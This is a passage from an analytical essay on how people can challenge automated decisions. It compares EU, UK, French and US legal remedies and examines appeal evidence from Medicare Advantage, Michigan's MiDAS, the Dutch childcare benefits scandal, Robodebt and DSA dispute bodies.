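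Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a social media platform that removes a user's post or suspends their account must send them a statement of reasons. The statement must set out the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the platform relied on, and whether it used automated means. All but the smallest platforms must also give the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay, and it can't leave the complaint entirely to software.

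### Outsiders with and without the last word

A user who loses her complaint, or decides not to make one, can take the dispute to an out-of-court settlement body. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of both the platforms and their users. Users pay little or nothing, and if the body decides in a user's favour, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform must engage in good faith, but these bodies cannot impose a binding settlement under Article 21(2) of the Act, so a platform can lose and still keep the post offline. The user would then have to go to court.

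Facebook has promised to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but the board exists only because the company chooses to keep it. The Act's settlement bodies don't need platforms' consent to exist, but they can't force a platform to follow their decisions.

Under the GDPR, people can appeal to stronger outside bodies, whose rulings are binding. They can complain to a data protection authority, which can order an organisation to disclose information, correct a record or stop using data unlawfully. If they disagree with the authority's ruling, a court can review it in full, as the Court of Justice held in separate cases about SCHUFA in December 2023. They can also sue the organisation directly.

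Current laws don't always bring the explanation promptly. CK won an order from the Austrian data protection authority, and in 2019 a federal court confirmed that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide meaningful information. The agency responsible for enforcing the order in Vienna then refused to act because it considered that the company had already done enough. CK had to go to another court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, and that court ruled in 2025. The whole dispute was about the explanation, and nobody involved had the task of deciding whether CK should have a phone contract.

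CK's case also shows a gap in what the GDPR requires these outsiders to decide. Suppose our applicant contests her refusal, and a member of staff considers her evidence and still says no. An authority can find that the review was a sham or that the scheme used inaccurate data. But Article 22(3) contains no substantive standard for when a lender must change its decision, as Kaminski and Urban's comparison shows. If the file is accurate and the review genuine, she may have nothing left to argue.

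French law goes further for public decisions. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a statute that lets public bodies make individual decisions solely by algorithm under certain conditions. The public body must state in the decision that an algorithm produced it, and must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it applied the algorithm to her. It can't rely solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without supervision. If she appeals to the public body, it can't use an algorithm alone to answer her. She can also go to an administrative court, which can demand information about the algorithm and annul the decision.

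### Which laws meet Pettit's standard on paper?

The table compares what each law gives someone who wants to challenge a decision.

| Law | Explanation | Duty to reconsider | Outside ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes, with exceptions | Binding, but limited to data protection law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, even if a person decides | No | None on whether the decision was right |
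| EU consumer credit directive | Yes | Yes | Depends on national law |
| Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, except for the smallest platforms | Not binding, unless the user goes to court |
| French law on public algorithms | Yes | Yes, by a person | Binding |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Yes, for solely automated decisions | Yes | Binding, but limited to data protection law |
| US credit statutes | Yes | Only of a credit bureau's records | Binding, but limited to breaches of the statutes |
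| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | If commercially reasonable | None that the consumer can seek under the act |

Article 86 and the American credit notice do not meet even the weak institutional requirement. Under both, a person gets reasons, but the deployer that refused her has no duty to answer an objection. Colorado's law comes closer, but whether anyone reviews her case depends partly on the deployer's costs. The GDPR, the consumer credit directive, the British act and the Digital Services Act meet the weak requirement for the decisions they cover.

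Only the French rules clearly meet the strong requirement that an independent body be able to overturn the decision. The GDPR meets it in part, since a court can enforce accurate records and a real review but may have no grounds to replace a bad judgement with a better one. This may be enough for a private lender if the applicant can borrow elsewhere, but it is harder to accept from a public scheme.

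General administrative law can provide what laws on data and AI leave out. In Britain, a claimant who disputes most decisions about Universal Credit can first ask the DWP to reconsider and then appeal to an independent tribunal. The tribunal can look at the facts afresh and substitute its own decision, whether a person or a machine made the original one. This is nearly everything the loan applicant would need. But the regulations on benefit appeals exclude refusals of a payment on account, the legal category that includes Universal Credit advances. A claimant who is refused an advance after the DWP's model flags her request can ask the department to reconsider, but she would have to seek judicial review in the High Court to get a binding ruling from outside the department.

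## How well do appeals against automated decisions work?

A right to appeal to a tribunal does little for a claimant who never uses it, or whose judge always sides with the department. The most complete figures on how often people appeal and win come from American health insurance and European social media. Insurers and platforms mix software with human judgement, and the figures don't separate the two, so neither set covers AI decisions alone.

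### Denials that few people challenge

Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers require advance approval for many treatments. If an insurer refuses, the patient or her doctor can ask it to reconsider, and if it still refuses, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests and refused 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the refusals. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices,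 but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a reversal rate of 67%. That figure covers only the six largest insurers and only non-urgent requests, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that appeals have become harder to win.

The averages combine services with very different reversal rates. The US health department's inspector general examined requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* reports that insurers denied 12% of the requests, patients appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. According to MedCity News (2026), a companion report found reversal rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

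It is tempting to conclude from the 80.7% that four denials in five were wrong. But the people who appealed were not a random sample. They may have had stronger cases than the others, or more determined doctors. Let *q* be the share of wrong decisions among the denials that nobody appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial that survived an appeal was right, then:

share of all denials that were wrong = 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *q*

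| Wrong among denials nobody appealed (*q*) | Wrong among all denials | Wrong denials left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.3% | 0 |
| 20% | 27% | about 726,000 |
| 80.7% | 80.7% | about 2.9 million |

Appeals corrected about 380,000 denials in every row. The same reversal rate is therefore possible whether appeals correct every mistaken denial or fewer than one in eight. Even the first term of the formula is uncertain, because some appeals succeed only when a doctor supplies a document missing from the original request.

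### The "90% error rate"

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, processed half of the nursing facility requests that the inspector general examined. It denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of the denials that patients appealed. NaviHealth also has a program called nH Predict, which projects how much care a patient will need. In 2023, patients and their heirs sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the program in place of doctors to deny care.

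Plaintiffs in the lawsuit over UnitedHealth's AI denials allege that the company reversed more than 90% of claim denials when patients appealed, according to *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026). Posts about the company's use of an AI with a "90% error rate" were circulating again in September 2026, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Even if the allegation is true, the figure is a reversal rate among people who appealed, which is weak evidence of how often the program is wrong.

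UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* called nH Predict a guide for families and care providers, and said the company does not use it to decide coverage. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet ruled on this, but its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company does not have to hand over the source code or data.

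In the same order, the court accepts UnitedHealth's evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that naviHealth denied 68% and 73% of requests for those two services, so its highest denial rates were for services where it doesn't use the program. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose significantly while the company was automating the process. This somewhat supports the suspicion that automation increased denials, but it doesn't establish that nH Predict caused the increase.

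### Michigan: most people who appealed were right

The error rate in decisions that people don't appeal is usually unknown. Michigan is an exception, because the state later reviewed tens of thousands of fraud findings that nobody had challenged.

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for claimants who had hidden earnings. One of its methods was to average a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. His average is $500 a week, so he appears to have concealed $500 in every week of his claim. (The Australian system that averaged annual incomes, known as Robodebt, made a similar mistake.)

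The agency then sent out questionnaires. Many allegedly went to online accounts that people no longer used, and the system allegedly found fraud by default if no answer came within ten days. A federal appeals court took these allegations as true for the purposes of its ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits. According to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time.

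People who appealed usually won. The auditor found that appeals confirmed fraud only 8% of the time. But for October 2013 to August 2015, the State of Michigan counted 4,955 cases resolved on appeal and 62,784 in which people paid or owed a penalty and never appealed. Only about 7% of these cases reached anyone outside the agency.

When the agency reviewed the other 62,784 cases, which nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made by itself and 44% of those in which the computer had referred the case to an investigator, according to the MIRS News Service. The appeal figures therefore exaggerated the error rate, but not by much, and most people who did not appeal would probably have won.

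A reversal did not always mean the claimant was innocent. In a partial count from May 2017, the averaging of wages accounted for 72% of reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had disallowed the practice, so the agency dropped these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, which employers often failed to do. Some of the people it cleared may have hidden earnings that it could no longer prove. An even higher figure often given in accounts of MiDAS, 93%, comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

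The remedies came late. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, and in 2017 it announced $20.8 million in refunds (Michigan Building Trades, *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*, 2017). It also agreed to revise its forms and to continue delaying collection while an appeal was pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). About 3,000 people waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a further $20 million settlement (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). In a case that reached the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023), a claimant named Scott was still arguing that her fraud notices had given her too little information and that her late appeal should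 be heard.

The best evidence for defenders of explanations comes from Michigan. Independent judges were available and ruled for most of the people who reached them. A notice that named the weeks in question and the supposed earnings would have let the man in the example answer with a pay slip and his dismissal letter. The notice would have been valuable because there was a judge to consider that evidence.

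### Why people don't appeal

Delay, as well as poor notice, can keep patients from appealing. Patients who appealed a nursing facility denial waited six days on average for an answer, and 17% waited ten days or more, according to AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates for Medicare Advantage*. Six days is a long wait for someone in a hospital bed who can't begin her recovery. AHCA/NCAL represents nursing facilities, which have a financial interest in these approvals, but the figures come from the inspector general.

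Some disputes last far longer. Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT, describe a patient called Walter whose insurer refused to pay for further care when she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars. Statistics on appeals would count her case as a success, although by the time of the ruling she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

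Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Users often found no instructions for starting an appeal, and some who did appeal never got a reply. People with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer the survey, but a platform could easily fix both problems.

Formal instructions may not be enough for people with little money or status. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people pursue claims to land ownership in rural India and to affordable housing in American cities. They found that even people with rights on paper faced serious barriers. Lawyers and NGO workers helped with much more than the wording of a complaint, and often stayed with a case through repeated visits and setbacks. Karusala and colleagues call this open-ended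 support "accompaniment", a term borrowed from global health. They conclude that organisations that use algorithms should do more to prevent wrongful denials, so that less of that work falls on the people they refuse.

Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals. Her interviewees expected that contesting a decision would mean working out what had happened together with officials and others who could help, rather than fighting the agency alone.

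She and her colleagues also ran an experiment in which 267 people judged the fairness of an imaginary loan decision. The researchers varied whether applicants received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system and whether applicants could appeal. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and a chance to appeal made them rate the procedure as fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. In a later study, however, human intervention improved ratings, and its effect depended on who the decision makers were, what kind of model they used and where the data came from.

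Explanations and appeals improved different ratings, which is evidence against the idea that people see an explanation as a substitute for an appeal. But these ratings can't show whether a system passes Pettit's tough-luck test, because someone who had only read about an appeal process might rate it well even if every appeal failed.

### Winning without getting the result

Most European social media users who challenge a decision do so through the platform's own complaint system. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions this way, and the platforms reversed 30% of them.

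Far fewer people go on to an independent settlement body, whose rulings don't bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes in the twelve months to March 2026 and could consider about 12,400 of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it saw the content. But in 72% of all its decisions, the platform had sent it no content to review, so it found for the user by default.

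| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| Upheld after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The two kinds of victory together make up 88% of outcomes, but most of those victories reflect only the platform's failure to cooperate. The 59% also comes from a selected group, because the platforms determined which cases the reviewers could examine. The problem is worst for suspended accounts, where the centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes but received enough material to review fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those.

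The centre began with a grant from the trust that administers Meta's Oversight Board, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* points out. This might also raise doubts about its independence, but its results show no obvious favour to Meta. When it reviewed removed posts, it overturned 55% of Facebook's decisions and 47% of Instagram's, compared with 49% of TikTok's.

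A user may win an appeal and find that nothing changes. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms follow its rulings, but User Rights, a settlement body in Berlin, does track this. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that TikTok's final treatment of disputed content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's did so in about 13%. Users got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and fewer than 7% against Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more. HateAid (2025), a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, also found serious deficiencies when it tested the complaint and settlement routes.

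The contrast between TikTok and Meta is close to what a republican would predict. Both companies face the same law and the same reviewers, but a user's chance of a remedy depends heavily on which company she is dealing with. Binding rulings would remove that dependence, but only if the reviewers had the content they needed to judge the case.

### The Netherlands: a court that upheld the harsh rule

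Dutch parents who lost their childcare allowance had an independent court whose rulings did bind the agency. For years it did them little good.

The benefits department of the Dutch tax service paid the allowance in advance and checked afterwards whether people were entitled to it. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials who examined a high-scoring application didn't learn why its score was high, and the British staff who decide on Universal Credit advances are in much the same position.

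The model helped determine whom the department investigated, but a legal rule set the size of the debts. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid all of their share, the department demanded the entire year's allowance back. Suppose a mother's childcare cost €10,000, of which the allowance covered €8,000, and she could prove she had paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. She had accounted for 95% of the cost, so a proportionate rule would have let her keep 95% of the allowance and repay €400. The department would have demanded all €8,000.

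Parents could object to the department, then go to a district court, and finally appeal to the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes. For most of the 2010s, the division held that the law required full repayment, and the district courts largely followed it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the department's treatment of a group of families and recommended compensation, but he could not order it. On 23 October 2019 the division reversed its position, although Parliament had not rewritten the law in the meantime. It ruled that the department could set the allowance in proportion to what parents had paid and had to weigh the consequences before reclaiming money.

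By then, the affair had affected tens of thousands of families, and many were deep in debt. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), found violations of basic principles of the rule of law and criticised the administrative courts, among others. The government resigned the following month. The Council of State reviewed its own conduct in 2021 and concluded that it had kept to the strict approach for too long.

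Here too, parents often couldn't find out what they had done wrong, and some received files with many pages blacked out. The tax service also withheld relevant documents from the courts. But better reasons would not have helped the mother in the example. Even if she had known exactly which €500 she had failed to document, and had argued that €8,000 was an absurd penalty for it, the court would still have ruled against her.

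For years, the judges treated the department's harsh reading of the statute as if parliament had required it. Republicans who distrust judges, as Bellamy does, might defend the court's restraint, since parliament seemed to have chosen the harsh rule. The 2019 rulings weaken this defence because they held that the same statute allowed a milder reading. An appeal body can therefore be independent, open to everyone and able to overturn decisions, and still leave people in the agency's power if it accepts the agency's view of the disputed question without examining it.

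### Do reviewers defer to the software?

A Dutch court deferred to a government department's reading of the law. Critics of AI decision systems worry more often about deference to the model, for which the experimental evidence is mixed.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received advice about an imaginary case, along with other information that contradicted it. Some were told the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, 904 participants followed either kind of advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person in the case. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, which took place shortly after the childcare scandal, showed no such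 pattern, perhaps because the scandal had made them more careful.

Staff sometimes notice when a score is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the child-protection tool in Allegheny County after a technical fault made it display some incorrect scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had other information about the family.

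Michigan's investigators had the same opportunity in principle, but 44% of the fraud findings in the cases referred to them later proved wrong, about half the rate for findings made by the computer alone. The investigators may have caught some of the computer's mistakes, or the computer may have referred stronger cases to them. Either way, many wrong accusations got through human review. Even an investigator who thinks independently can repeat the computer's mistake if she works from the same averaged wages.

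Employers can also discourage staff from disagreeing with an algorithm. Managers at UnitedHealth set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to a STAT investigation described in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. A stay of 22 days instead of a projected 20 would have missed that target by a wide margin, even if the employee thought the patient needed the extra two days. Laboratory studies of trust in algorithms can't detect this pressure, because participants don't answer to a manager.

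These people were all making or checking initial decisions, not hearing appeals as outside judges. An outside judge is freer to disagree because she has no productivity target to meet, but she still needs evidence that isn't in the deployer's file.

### Does the prospect of an appeal make decision makers more careful?

The nursing facility figures suggest that the threat of appeal only weakly deters organisations from making decisions they expect to reverse. Out of every 100 denials, patients appeal 18 and insurers reverse about 17, so about 83 stand. An insurer that cared only about its costs would have little reason to change its approach, even though it loses almost every appeal.

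Outside review may still affect how insurers handle appeals. Medicare Advantage insurers, whose upheld denials automatically go to an outside reviewer, reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The rate was 47% for Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% for plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which has automatic outside review. According to KFF, the inspector general suggested that automatic review gives insurers a reason to look more closely at their own denials first.

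The three groups of patients differ in age, income and the care they need, so the comparison is rough. Comparing the same insurer across markets is more informative. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but only 54% in its marketplace plans, which fits the inspector general's explanation. UnitedHealth fits it less well, since it reversed 81% in Medicaid without automatic review. UnitedHealth also refused a larger share of requests in Medicare Advantage (17%) than in Medicaid (11%), so even if outside review leads insurers to reverse more denials on appeal, it doesn't clearly lead them to deny fewer requests in the first place.

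Platforms provide similar evidence. When a user complains to User Rights, it sends her explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before anyone rules on the case. Eder and colleagues report that platforms did so in 35.8% of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. Some platforms evidently find it worthwhile to reconsider once an outsider is involved, but only after the user has complained.

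### Software that drafts and decides appeals

AI tools may soon lead more patients to appeal when insurers deny them care. Counterforce Health, a non-profit in North Carolina, offers a free AI assistant that drafts these appeals, and in November 2025 the news service Stateline described it as one of several such tools. If they doubled the share of nursing facility denials that people appeal, from 18% to 36%, and the new cases were slightly weaker, so that the reversal rate on appeal fell to 90%, insurers would reverse about 32 denials in every 100, up from 17, and wrongful denials would become considerably more expensive for them.

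Drafting tools help most with the parts of an appeal that depend on writing. They can turn a patient's notes into an argument that refers to her insurer's criteria, which would otherwise take a lawyer or an experienced doctor. They can't supply a notice that never arrived, or go with somebody to a housing office for months of visits. An agency that suddenly received twice as many appeals might also take longer to decide each one, or use software to answer them.

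Some dispute bodies are already starting to use AI to decide cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a private organisation, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be settled from documents alone. Both sides have to agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews its draft award before issuing it. A person who has lost her benefits is in a weaker position than two building firms, because she may have no other forum.

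Nevada went further in 2024, when it hired Google to build a system that reads the transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and drafts rulings for a human referee to check. Officials hoped it would cut hours of writing to minutes. Faster rulings would help claimants who have no income while they wait, and a referee who has heard the witnesses is well placed to spot a bad draft. But checking every finding against the transcript would use up the time saved, so she will be under pressure to check less. Courts that hear further appeals generally accept a referee's findings of fact, so a mistake she lets through may be very hard to correct.

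## Can appeals by individuals correct a fault in a whole system?

Suppose the loan applicant appeals to an independent tribunal and wins. The tribunal orders the scheme to remove the missed payment from her file and give her the loan. But the payment got onto her file because the scheme's software matches credit records to applicants by name, and it will go on doing so. The next applicant with a common name may be refused because of somebody else's debts, and she will have to win her own appeal.

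A tribunal usually decides only the case in front of it. It may not know that other people have the same problem, and even if it does, it may have no power to make the scheme change its method.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, kept running for years after people started winning appeals against it. Robodebt used a fixed formula rather than a model trained on earlier cases, but an agency could also keep using a machine-learning system after people won appeals against it.

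The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. When the figures differed, the person had to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, or didn't explain it, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights under review. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, later investigated the scheme. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years.

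Suppose a student earns $13,000 in ten fortnights of full-time work. She then studies for the other sixteen fortnights of the year on a benefit, truthfully declaring no income. The software averages her wages over all 26 fortnights, which gives $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of $200 in each of the sixteen fortnights. She gets a bill for $3,200 although she owes nothing, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

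Before Robodebt, staff rarely used averaging, and usually when the person agreed or other evidence suggested that their income was steady. Staff also asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, people had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier.

The government had early warnings. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes legal advice from 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In the same year, the department that assessed income found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff worked out by hand. Officials nonetheless didn't mention averaging in their proposal to Cabinet ministers, and promised no change in how the department assessed income. In a pilot, about 60% of people didn't respond to the department, so averaging would be used to decide a large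 share of cases.

People who disputed a debt could ask for an internal review and then appeal to the independent Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal could set aside a person's debt, but its ruling didn't bind the department in other cases. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that later took office, told parliament that from 2016 onwards the tribunal had questioned the legal basis for averaging. One tribunal member, Professor Terry Carney, ruled against the scheme five times.

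The commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", and the department carried on averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that so few people heard about the rulings because the government didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that even the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted never reading an important 2017 ruling.

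Losing individual cases cost the department very little. If 1,000 people had each won an appeal against a $2,000 debt, it would have given up $2 million. The government eventually refunded or cancelled about $2.5 billion, more than a thousand times as much. Carney told ABC News (2023) that if the department had acted on his decisions, the scheme might have affected only a few hundred people. That number is probably too low, because the department had been raising debts since 2015, but an early public defeat could have spared many people.

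Other checks failed too. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme. The commission found that two departments deceived his office, partly by withholding the 2014 legal advice. In 2018 he again raised doubts about averaging, without success.

A challenge in the Federal Court finally ended the scheme, though the department avoided a ruling for some time. It had received legal advice that one woman had a "very good" chance of winning a test case. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that it chose to recalculate her debt from her actual income, so the court did not rule on the question. Eight months after that advice, in November 2019, the department stopped using averaging as the only basis for a debt. Later that month, the court declared another woman's debt invalid, with the government's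 consent.

The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of everyone affected) in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start.

The tribunal worked much as it should for the people who reached it. It was independent, examined the law for itself, and could overturn the decision. Everybody else would have benefited only if the rulings had been public or the department had been required to apply them to similar debts.

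### A public that can tell how it is governed

Lazar argues that secrecy of this kind undermines legitimacy in itself. Under his *publicity requirement*, when officials or companies govern people and the stakes are high, their power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can determine that it is. Those members must be able to tell whether decision makers follow proper procedures and have the right to decide.

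He argues in part that people can't hold the powerful to limits if they can't tell when someone has exceeded them. He also compares authorising a government to consenting to what another person does. Consent means little if you don't know what you have consented to, and you can't sensibly withdraw it if you don't know whether you have given it.

Lazar imagines a town that chooses 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record of the result. One of them tells you to pick up some litter, but she can't prove that she is a constable. He concludes that the town tried to give her authority over you and failed.

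If this is right, decision makers owe explanations first to the whole political community, and only second to the person a decision affects. Suppose an official makes a good decision that she had no right to make. The person it affects may have little to complain about, but she has wronged everyone who was entitled to a say in who decides.

Officials needn't explain every decision in advance, but they must be able to do so when the community asks. Often they should explain the system as a whole, especially if each decision matters little but the combined effect is large. Lazar thinks citizens need to know what rules the software applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, who authorised it, and whether an engineer's arbitrary choice could have changed the results. He doesn't think they need to understand the inner workings of a neural network.

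Robodebt is one of his examples, because an explanation of its debts revealed a rule that the government had no business applying. (He describes averaging as something deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s. The commission's account is that averaging was lawful in limited circumstances, and that Robodebt went far beyond them.)

One objection to explaining a system publicly is that people who know how it works can cheat it. Lazar replies that the government can then explain it in confidence to the public's representatives, as an army might explain its use of AI to a parliamentary committee. This depends heavily on honest officials. In Robodebt, officials misled both cabinet ministers and the Ombudsman, the sort of people who might receive a confidential explanation. Representatives would therefore need the power to inspect documents for themselves.

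Robodebt also shows that publicity may not be enough. Critics had exposed the averaging method by early 2017, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. Lazar can accept this, because publicity is only one of his conditions of legitimacy.

### Justifying the whole system

Pamuk also thinks the public should come first, but she wants governments to justify their systems as well as describe them. She lists five things that a government could justify:

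1. why a particular person received the decision she did;
2. the rule or algorithm that produced it;
3. the choice of what the system should optimise;
4. how, and how well, its developers trained it to do that;
5. its effects on society, including who gains and who loses.

Most work on explanation is about individual decisions and algorithms. Pamuk instead emphasizes the system's purpose, training and social effects, partly because officials may be unable to defend a model's patterns in terms that make sense. If a child-protection model gives a family a higher score because of its postcode or shopping habits, officials can report this without knowing why it should matter. They can still say what they wanted the model to predict and which mistakes they most wanted to avoid.

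She also thinks that introducing such a model is like adopting a new policy, because it distributes benefits and burdens in new ways, and people judge a policy such as a budget by more than whether it is legal. Following Waldron, she distinguishes *forensic* accountability, which tests conduct against established rules, from *agent-centred* accountability, in which an agent answers to the people it works for, by standards those people choose. She wants officials to answer to the public in this second way, in legislatures, open hearings and citizens' forums, and under pressure from journalists and protesters.

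Under the "Catch and Revoke" visa policy, a justification of this kind would cover how developers defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, whether the tool affects some nationalities more than others, and how many mistaken revocations the government will accept to catch one supporter. Suppose the tool reviews 100,000 students, 100 of whom support terrorist groups, and flags 90 of the supporters and 1% of everyone else. It then flags 999 innocent students, so only about one flagged student in twelve is a supporter, even though the tool classifies about 99% of all students correctly. A student who proved her innocence on appeal still couldn't discover this ratio from her case.

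The visa policy is also a difficulty for Pamuk. Agent-centred accountability gives power to the people in whose name a government acts, and foreign students have no vote. American voters might hear a full justification, find it convincing and leave the students no better off.

The British A-level algorithm of 2020 suits her argument better. A good student at a weak school would probably have had a poor case on appeal, because the algorithm had applied its rule correctly. The rule itself was unfair because it relied on the past results of the student's school, and people could see the unfairness only by comparing schools. After the protests, the government let students use the grades their schools had assessed if these were higher, so even students who had never appealed got a remedy.

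Pamuk uses this case against Lazar, whose approach she considers forensic. She thinks the algorithm would pass his tests because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate on any legally protected ground. This is a little unfair to Lazar, who also wants the value judgements in a system's design on public record so that people can object to them. Favouring past averages over individual merit is one of those judgements. Her criticism is more convincing as a warning to lawyers who would check only whether a system is legal.

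The public has had plenty of information about Allegheny County's family screening tool but little justification for it. The tool uses records of mental health treatment, homelessness, jail and probation, among others. Its designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and an evaluation commissioned by the county found no significant bias. Other researchers concluded that its predictions were racially unequal and that staff had reduced the effect by distrusting them. Another critic argued that the tool discriminates against poor families. Pamuk thinks county officials should defend their goals and trade-offs in a public forum that affected families can reach. More statistics wouldn't settle whether it is acceptable to judge parents by their use of public services.

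### Group challenges and rules made in advance

Pettit's representative and regulative forms of contestation correspond roughly to challenges on behalf of everyone a system affects and rules that restrict the system in advance. Pamuk mostly describes accountability after the event, though she also thinks the public should have a part in design.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, draw on Pettit and other democratic theorists to identify three conditions for collective challenges. People must be able to organise, power must be divided among bodies that can check one another, and there must be sources of information that the powerful don't control. They focus mainly on private AI companies, but cite Robodebt as a case in which many kinds of pressure worked together, including complaints, a whistleblower, social media campaigns, lawsuits and parliamentary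 inquiries.

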